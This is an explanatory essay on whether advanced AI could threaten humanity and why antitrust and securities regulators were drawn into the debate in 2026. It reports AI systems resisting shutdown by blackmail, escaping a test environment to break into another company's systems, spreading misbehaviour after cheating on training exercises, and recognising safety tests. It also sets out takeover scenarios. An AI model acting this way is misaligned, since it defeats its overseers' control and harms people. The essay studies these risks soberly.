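# Whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, and why market regulators have been asked to consider it

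## What the claim is and which regulators it has reached

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction or to people permanently losing the ability to shape their own future. Some people who build the most capable systems take it seriously, while other specialists think it is remote or poorly defined. In 2026 the argument reached officials who ordinarily deal with cartels, mergers, product rules and share offerings, most of them under laws that do not mention human survival.

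On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, its chief rival. Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models. Coxon accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

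Researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but this time people still working at Anthropic agreed in public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, for making it pursue the aims its developers intend. His worry was about future systems, and he stressed that the risk from current models was low. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* included that qualification, but many retellings dropped it.

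Some readers took all this for advertising, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied it, and Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That weakens the theory that he was talking up the share price, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister in Britain, thought governments should act whether or not it was advertising, and called for a treaty on superintelligence.

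Three days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and a narrow waiver from competition law so that rivals could discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded on 15 September. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quoted him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Ferguson said this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His reported remarks concerned the companies' motives and the barriers that new rivals might face, and he offered no view on whether AI could kill anyone.

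### Four claims that people run together

Public argument about "AI risk" slides between serious harm, catastrophe, loss of control and extinction.

Few people dispute that AI can do serious harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Catastrophic risk covers much larger harms, such as mass deaths, though different laws set different thresholds. Even an AI that follows its instructions could contribute to a catastrophe, for example if terrorists used it to design a biological weapon.

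Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The cause that worries researchers most is misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Losing control need not be fatal or permanent. For example, a weak system might escape its operators' control for a weekend and do little damage. But a permanent and general loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because humanity would no longer decide its own future.

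Extinction is the strongest of the claims, and it needs an additional argument for why a system beyond control would kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon's posts. He expects that without better alignment "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that "most people could die" if so. He presents the deaths as a possibility rather than an expectation, and "most people" is still short of everyone.

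Reporting on the subject is less careful. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives the same range as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe. These are different predictions, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which one Hinton made.

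Opinion polls also measure different concerns. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which The Straits Times covered in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found the same percentage worried that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

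This distinction matters in practice for regulators because a law about mass-casualty incidents can apply to an AI developer without any official deciding whether extinction is possible.

### From one sentence in 2023 to autumn 2026

The extinction claim entered mainstream politics on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading laboratories signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. So did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement gives no probability, date or explanation of how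 extinction would happen, which presumably made it easier for people who disagree on those points to sign.

Two months before the May statement, Elon Musk and others had signed a letter seeking a pause in AI development. The suspicion that such warnings are salesmanship dates from about the same time. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline on the May statement whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

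Lichtenberg describes three resignations and an appeal to the US government. Hinton had left Google that same May to speak freely. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, writing in a post viewed by 6.1 million people that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, and his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million views. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers (Nolan's count is more than 1,300) asked the US government to support tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

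Coxon's message was much the same as Leike's or Sharma's, but it reached an audience many times larger. Lichtenberg attributes this mostly to timing, because American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026 and the public was already hostile to the industry. He also cites the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such cascades amplify both true and false warnings, so a hundred million views are poor evidence for the claim, though they help explain why politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, promised a bill to pause development.

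By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption, a statute that removes specified conduct from the scope of competition law. The Trump administration described the bid as an attempt to gain protection from rivals, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### What each regulator may consider

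A competition authority enforces the law against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. In the United States, this law is called antitrust, and the FTC and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department both enforce it. Britain has the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In the EU, the European Commission enforces competition law alongside national authorities.

These authorities all assess how a deal or an agreement affects competition. Safety can count as an aspect of quality. If two developers that had competed to offer the more trustworthy model merged, customers might be worse off, and an authority could object. But an authority cannot ordinarily block a merger because the technology itself is dangerous. In Britain, even national security is a matter for ministers rather than the CMA. European and British law are somewhat more flexible than American law on agreements.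 Both can exempt an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and real competition survives.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, mainly by making companies disclose what a reasonable investor would want to know. Before a company sells shares to the public, SEC staff read its prospectus and can demand clearer or fuller statements. They do not judge whether the business is sound or whether it benefits the world.

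Only the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act have a direct mandate to look at the danger. The Act is a product law that sets conditions for AI systems and models that companies put on the European market. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses (the Act calls them "general-purpose AI models"). Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The AI Office's work is separate from that of the Commission's competition officials, who examine markets.

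### The American rules on agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would forbid most business contracts, so courts have long held that it prohibits only unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

The per se rule makes certain agreements between competitors illegal regardless of their justification. The FTC lists fixing prices, dividing up markets and rigging bids. From 2011 to 2013, for example, StarKist conspired with others to fix the price of canned tuna sold in American shops. It received a criminal fine of $100 million, the statutory maximum, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *StarKist Ordered to Pay $100 Million Criminal Fine for Antitrust Violation*. Under the per se rule, a company in that position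 cannot defend itself by proving that the agreed price was fair or that it spent the proceeds on cleaner canneries, because the agreement itself is the offence.

If the tuna companies had instead agreed to can less fish, prices would still have risen. Output restrictions are therefore also suspect under competition law. These are agreements between competitors to make, develop or release less than they otherwise would. A pact among AI developers to hold back new models would, on its face, be an output restriction.

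Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Despite the name, not every good reason counts. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The trial court had rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not need to decide. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in a particular industry must ask Congress for an exemption.

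This precedent makes it harder to defend a slowdown by pointing to extinction, because a court can decide the case without ruling on that risk. But it does not make all cooperation on safety unlawful. In its advice on professional codes, the FTC accepts that competitors may adopt reasonable ethical rules to protect the public, but objects when those rules stop members from competing on price or other terms.

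It is also not always obvious which test a court will use. American egg producers cut their flocks, and one of them, Cal-Maine, said the programmes were a response to demands for better treatment of hens, according to Food Processing's *Jury Awards $17.8 Million to Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestle*. In *Kraft Foods Global, Inc. v. United Egg Producers, Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied the rule of reason to each alleged restraint. The jury found the producers liable anyway. A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge of the same court sent price-fixing claims against turkey producers to trial under the per se rule and dismissed the rule-of-reason claims.

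The Justice Department can prosecute violations of the Sherman Act as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years. The FTC brings civil cases against the same conduct under its own statute. Private parties can also sue and collect three times their losses. Agency guidance is a regulator's statement of how it will apply existing law. Even when favorable, it gives limited protection because it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

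### Three routes to a market regulator

The extinction claim first reaches these bodies as an argument about competition. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the danger but "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. An opinion column in The Financial Express argued that if OpenAI spends another six months testing a model while Anthropic and Google carry on, OpenAI may lose its lead. Each company might prefer a slower industry, but none wants to slow down alone. If that is right, the rivalry that competition authorities exist to protect is part of what makes the technology dangerous.

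The issue also reaches regulators through competition law, because the obvious remedy is for the companies to slow down together, and that cooperation may be illegal. Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable way to work together" on the pace of releases. It included the word "lawful" because an antitrust lawyer may see a joint delay as an output restriction, even if the delay reassures safety researchers.

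The claim's remaining route to regulators is the stock market. In June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering that, by Nolan's account, could value the company at nearly $2 trillion. A prospectus must contain risk factors, which describe what could make the investment lose value. These usually concern lawsuits, competitors and the loss of key staff. Anthropic's lawyers had to work out what to write after the company's head of alignment science said publicly that AI might kill everyone within ten years.

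## The argument that advanced AI could end humanity, and the objections

Hubinger's figure comes from an argument older than Anthropic. The most careful version is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The paper sets out the premises one at a time, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which step is wrong.

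The argument is that people will build AI systems far more capable than themselves, and that training will not reliably give those systems the aims their developers intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more power and impossible to achieve after a shutdown, so a system with the wrong aims would have a reason to gather power and resist correction. It would also have enough reach in the real world to do so, and people would fail to stop it.

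Carlsmith compares this risk with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, whereas a capable AI system with the wrong aims would work against the people trying to fix it. This distinguishes the worry from the usual ones about dangerous machinery.

### Building systems more capable than people

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. Unlike a chess program, which plans only chess moves, they also model the world well enough to work out what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

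Few critics call such systems impossible. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run billions of cycles in that time, and software, unlike a brain, can be copied. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it will very probably arrive within a few years, because capabilities have improved steadily for a decade and AI already writes much of the code for its successors.

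The serious objections are about timing. The 2026 essay *On AI Doom* argues that developers have used up most of the text worth training on, and that the trial-and-error training they now rely on needs vastly more computing power for each gain and produces skills that transfer poorly between subjects. Its author gives a 60 percent chance that in ten years people will still be better than AI at a meaningful share of mental work.

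*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its experts' forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 poll on when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it comes this century. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction, said 2047. If either group is right, Hubinger's ten-year window is too short. The rest of the argument would still hold, but safety researchers would have another two decades to work on the problem.

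### Training and unintended aims

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a vast number of numerical settings until its outputs score well on whatever they are measuring. They do not program its aims directly, so they judge what it has learned to pursue by watching what it does. Amodei describes the process as closer to growing something than building it.

This can fail because the score is a poor measure of what the developers wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells the case of an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Even with a good score, an agent can learn the wrong goal if something else accompanied high scores during training. Another agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected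 them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks such examples prove much less than people assume. A system that cares slightly too much whether humans drink green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument requires aims so wrong that the system would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve them, and the examples come from very simple programs. Modern language models understand what people mean. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with orders to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for the right moral reasons.

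This test is weak because GPT-4o is an old model and because it showed only that the model could state the right answer. The worry is that a superintelligence could know what people want and still act against it. How a model acts when it has tools and something to gain is better evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Amodei describes a laboratory experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, faced shutdown and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled whether it was shut down. Models from the other leading developers often did the same.

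In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training exercises but left it ways to do so. After cheating, it became destructive in unrelated ways, as though it had taken on the role of a bad character. The wider misbehaviour stopped when researchers changed the instructions to say that cheating was welcome because it helped them find flaws in the exercises.

Critics call this kind of research entrapment, since the experimenters construct situations that invite bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that no one has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. His reply seems right, and it makes it plausible that training could give a model bad aims by accident, but it doesn't show how often those aims would be catastrophic. The easy fix in the cheating experiment is also some evidence that developers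 can repair such faults once they find them.

Harmful tendencies in an AI model can be hard to find by testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its pre-release safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings to suppress its recognition of tests, its behaviour got worse. A clean result before release may therefore mean only that the model detected the test and behaved better because of it.

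### Why almost any aim makes power useful

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, because these help with a wide range of final goals. He called this instrumental convergence. For example, a delivery company, a charity and a crime syndicate want different things, but all of them could use more money.

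Thorstad objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power is useful to it. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The usefulness of power does even less to show that an agent would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering everyone else, which is what the argument needs.

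Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose that shutting an agent down leads to one outcome, while leaving it on keeps three others open. If the agent is equally likely to rank the four outcomes in any order, there is a three in four chance that its favourite requires staying on. With 1,000 outcomes open instead of three, the chance rises to 1,000 in 1,001. So most possible preferences favour keeping options open.

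But developers do not choose a system's preferences at random, and the theorem describes agents that choose perfectly, which real ones don't. It also does not cover whether agents would harm people to keep their options open. Thorstad concludes that neither this theorem nor the informal arguments establish that AI would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

Amodei, whose company publicises the danger more than most, agrees with much of this. He accuses pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. In his experience, models do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. They absorb a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among those characters.

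Amodei does not conclude that AI systems are safe. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction, or take an idea about animal welfare to the point of seeking to eliminate humanity. His argument requires no general law about AI systems' goals, only that the systems are capable, persistent and hard to control, and that some of their strange behaviour turns out to be destructive.

This version is harder to refute, and the difference affects what people should do. If power-seeking follows from having goals at all, better training helps little unless it gets the goals almost exactly right, but if power-seeking is a defect that occurs at some rate, developers can try to make it rarer.

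### From a data centre to the physical world

A system with no body could still pay people, including people willing to break the law. Amodei points out that people already do plenty of work for someone they have never met. The system's other options, according to Carlsmith, include persuasion, blackmail, hacking, inventing new technology and running many copies of itself that work together. It might also gain power peacefully, by selling services that people want.

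Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worried about this problem for longer than almost anyone, goes much further. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he imagines a system that designs microscopic machines, hires people over the internet to make the first parts, and lets the machines spread unnoticed into every human bloodstream before they kill everyone at once. He thinks the only real obstacle for such a system is thinking deeply and well enough.

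Carlsmith answered that AI takeover scenarios are harder to construct without such nanotechnology, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking. New technologies also tend to improve gradually, as aeroplanes did after first flights of a few hundred feet. Some science needs laboratories and physical experiments, which take time however fast the scientist thinks.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They argue that intelligence is not power, because a system's power depends on what people connect it to, and businesses and governments take decades to reorganise themselves around a general-purpose technology such as electricity. They also argue that an organisation that had watched a system misread simple instructions would never put it in charge of anything important. This is persuasive about banks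 and hospitals, but it fits less well with systems that take access nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Whether people could correct the failure

Carlsmith does not think misaligned systems would necessarily take control. He expects early failures to provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps outright bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. Societies have also mostly refrained from human cloning. He counts a failure as large-scale if it causes more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. By one estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so damage can pass that threshold without humans losing control of civilisation.

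Correction could still fall short in several ways. Capabilities might rise too quickly for problems to be fixed in time, because AI has automated the work of improving AI. Safe methods might cost more than risky ones, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage to competitors who do not use them. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years after release, until misbehaving was worth the risk, so there would be no early failures to serve as warnings.

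Amodei doubts that other AI systems could keep a rogue one in check, much as people restrain one another. Developers use similar training methods, and most systems may derive from a handful of base models, so they could all fail in the same way. Some weapons also favour the attacker, and a majority of well-behaved systems would not be enough to defend against them.

Carlsmith argues that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity, but he does not try to prove that it would cause extinction. The system he describes might kill people because they were in its way, not out of hatred, or it might ruin their food, water and air through indifference.

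### Misuse and gradual loss of influence

Catastrophe could also come from systems that do exactly what their users ask. Amodei thinks engineered plagues have been rare partly because the people able to make one seldom want to. A molecular biologist with the skill has a career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill at random doesn't know how. A model that could guide an amateur through the work over weeks or months would supply the missing skill. Anthropic's own measurements indicated that models in mid-2025 may already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Other defences are patchy. In an MIT study Amodei cites, 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order supplied some containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

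Amodei himself raises the best objection, that few killers would want to use such a weapon. It takes months of patience, may infect the attacker, and cannot easily single out particular victims. He calls this reluctance "very flimsy protection", because it would take only one determined group to carry out an attack.

Even so, a pandemic would be an unlikely route to extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that even the worst disease might miss some remote island or an uncontacted Amazonian tribe. One possible exception is "mirror life", organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones. It's possible that nothing on Earth could digest them, and in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades, but the timing and effects are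 very uncertain. Amodei is less worried about cyberattacks, for which criminals and states already use AI, because they are much less likely to kill people and he sees some hope that defenders can keep up.

He worries more about powerful institutions than about loners. A dictator needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI could remove that limit. A government that alone had such systems might dominate other countries permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe for everyone outside the ruling group.

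Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied similar reasoning to free societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is part of why they serve people at all, and it weakens each time an AI system replaces a person. People could lose influence this way even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. The process would be slow, so voters would have time to object, and they could tax the owners of AI or restrict what it may do. But people tend to notice a loss of bargaining power late, when they have less left to use. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has a good way to measure how far it has gone or to say when it would become irreversible.

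### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these gives the chance that all six hold. The forecasting company Good Judgment, funded by Open Philanthropy, later asked superforecasters to assess the same premises. Carlsmith reports their final medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares also gave rough figures.

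| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look acceptable | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% |
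| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |

Carlsmith's arithmetic is correct. Multiplying his first two figures gives 52 percent, and multiplying by the remaining four in turn lowers that to 20.8, 13.5, 5.4 and 5.1 percent. By his numbers, the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster was 13.5 percent, more than twice the 5.1 percent chance of an existential one.

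Changing one premise changes the result in proportion. If Carlsmith had put the difficulty of alignment at 80 percent instead of 40, his estimate would have doubled to 10.3 percent. If he had used the superforecasters' 5 percent for disempowerment, it would have fallen to 0.6 percent. If we treat the first two premises as settled, since companies are now spending enormous sums to build capable agents, his other four figures from 2021 multiply to 9.9 percent.

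Carlsmith later raised his own total to above 10 percent in a note added in May 2022, though he did not revise the premises one by one. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future. He never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the 2021 result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He was not an outlier among people who tried the exercise. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he later revised to about 4, according to the Alignment Newsletter.

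The superforecasters in the table thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that such systems would arrive and that making them safe would be hard. Nearly all of their optimism comes from the later steps, where they expected people to contain the damage. Carlsmith notes that their 40 percent for the last premise is partly an ethical judgement about whether a future run by AI would be bad. Whether 0.2 or 5 percent is nearer the truth therefore depends mostly on how well companies and governments respond when an AI system goes wrong.

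Soares objects to multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, a criticism known as the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people hesitate to call anything 95 percent likely. If they cautiously give every step 50 percent, three steps multiply to 12.5 percent and six to 1.6 percent, whatever the subject. They may also judge later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage because nobody responded to the warnings, the next failure should look more likely than it does now.

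Survival can also be described as a chain of conditions that must all hold. In Soares's illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community that takes the problem seriously. Someone who assigned these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent and multiplied them would conclude that the chance of survival was 22.5 percent. Assigning moderate probabilities to each condition can therefore make either survival or catastrophe look unlikely, depending on which outcome is broken into conditions.

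Carlsmith accepts part of this. Catastrophe could come by routes that his premises leave out, so he treats 5 percent as a lower bound. But some predictions do require several things to go a certain way, and he answers that a forecaster has to judge how many. When he reduces his own argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, he gets 4.6 percent. The number of steps therefore did not keep his estimate low, although he concedes that he was already used to the longer version. He also thinks that people might survive without one of Soares's three conditions, in which case the 22.5 percent is too pessimistic.

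The superforecasters' estimates offer a rough test of the fallacy. Their medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their overall estimate was 1 percent. Part of that gap may arise because multiplying a group's medians does not give the median of its members' own products. Even if the whole gap were bias, correcting it would leave their estimate far from Soares's.

### Is catastrophe the default?

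The fullest popular statement of the most pessimistic view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. They mean the title almost literally, for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. They argue that training instills whatever drives happen to produce good scores. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but humans then invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence's drives could be just as loosely related to its training, and keeping people alive and free is unlikely to be the best way to satisfy them. Nobody can say exactly how it would win, they argue, just as a novice playing a chess grandmaster can predict the result but not the moves. Developers would also have to succeed on the first try, because they would have tested their methods only on systems too weak to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares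 want an international halt.

The point about the first attempt is their strongest. The analogy with evolution is weaker, because developers can, if imperfectly, inspect what they are producing and change course on purpose, which evolution could not do. Carlsmith made this reply to Soares years before the book came out.

Amodei rejects the idea that disaster is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He thinks the danger depends on how developers build AI and what governments require of them, and that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. He proposes training that shapes a model's character, research into models' inner workings, close monitoring, and laws that force companies to disclose what they find. But he also told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

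He has a commercial interest in believing that a careful company can build this technology safely. Carlsmith, who had just agreed to join the same company, was not as confident, and wrote in his 2025 post that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence. He thought the best available plan was to get lucky or to have less capable AI systems solve the problem first. He still thought he could do more good inside Anthropic than outside it.

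Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should not start from superintelligence. They expect people to keep control of AI by the means they use with other technologies, such as audits, access limits, liability and backup systems. They prefer policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure, and they warn that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Their view assumes that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. That assumption becomes much less safe if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI.

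Other critics think the subject takes attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. When the letter calling for a pause appeared in 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that it dwelt on imaginary risks and ignored real ones, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Those harms do not depend on any forecast. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms. This is decent evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about legislators and regulators, who have limited time and staff.

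The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts produced with Yoshua Bengio as chair, is the nearest thing to an official scientific view. Published in February 2026, before that summer's incidents, it concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The report describes deep disagreement among experts over how likely loss of control is, and does not endorse any probability.

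### What the estimates measure

The best-documented attempt to collect estimates of the risk from a group is a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, who were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The other well-known figures are individuals' own estimates.

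| Who | When and how | What they were estimating | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Survey, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI specialists | Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters | Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists | Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% (median) |
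| Superforecasters | Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% (median) |
| Superforecasters | Carlsmith's premises, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% |
| Dario Amodei | Interview, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Public statements | Extinction caused by AI | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger | Post on X, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

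Hubinger gave a smaller number than Amodei, but his claim is much stronger because he specified that everyone dies, and soon. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, was less specific. In the post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes, he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and gave no figure.

The wording of a survey question can change the answers. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This group's median answer was 10 percent, higher than the median for the general question. Loss of control is only one way AI might cause these outcomes, so the risk from it cannot exceed the total risk from AI. Either the two groups happened to differ, or mentioning a specific mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

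The estimates also depend on who is asked. People who think the risk is trivial rarely make a career of studying it, and Carlsmith says his own friends and colleagues are heavily selected for concern. Superforecasters have no such stake, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years. The tournament was supposed to let each side learn from the other, but their views did not converge. One participant later complained that their group hardly argued. Track records have not settled the disagreement either, since the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

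*On AI Doom* gives Hinton's estimate of the risk as 50 percent. Hinton has explained that this is roughly his own view, and that he quotes a lower figure out of respect for colleagues who disagree.

Each of these figures is a person's degree of belief, not a frequency. An insurer can estimate how many drivers in a thousand will crash next year because it has records of millions of drivers, but no one has records of civilisations that built superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy because they rest neither on past cases nor on a tested theory. Axios notes that inside an AI company "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear the odds of a plane crashing.

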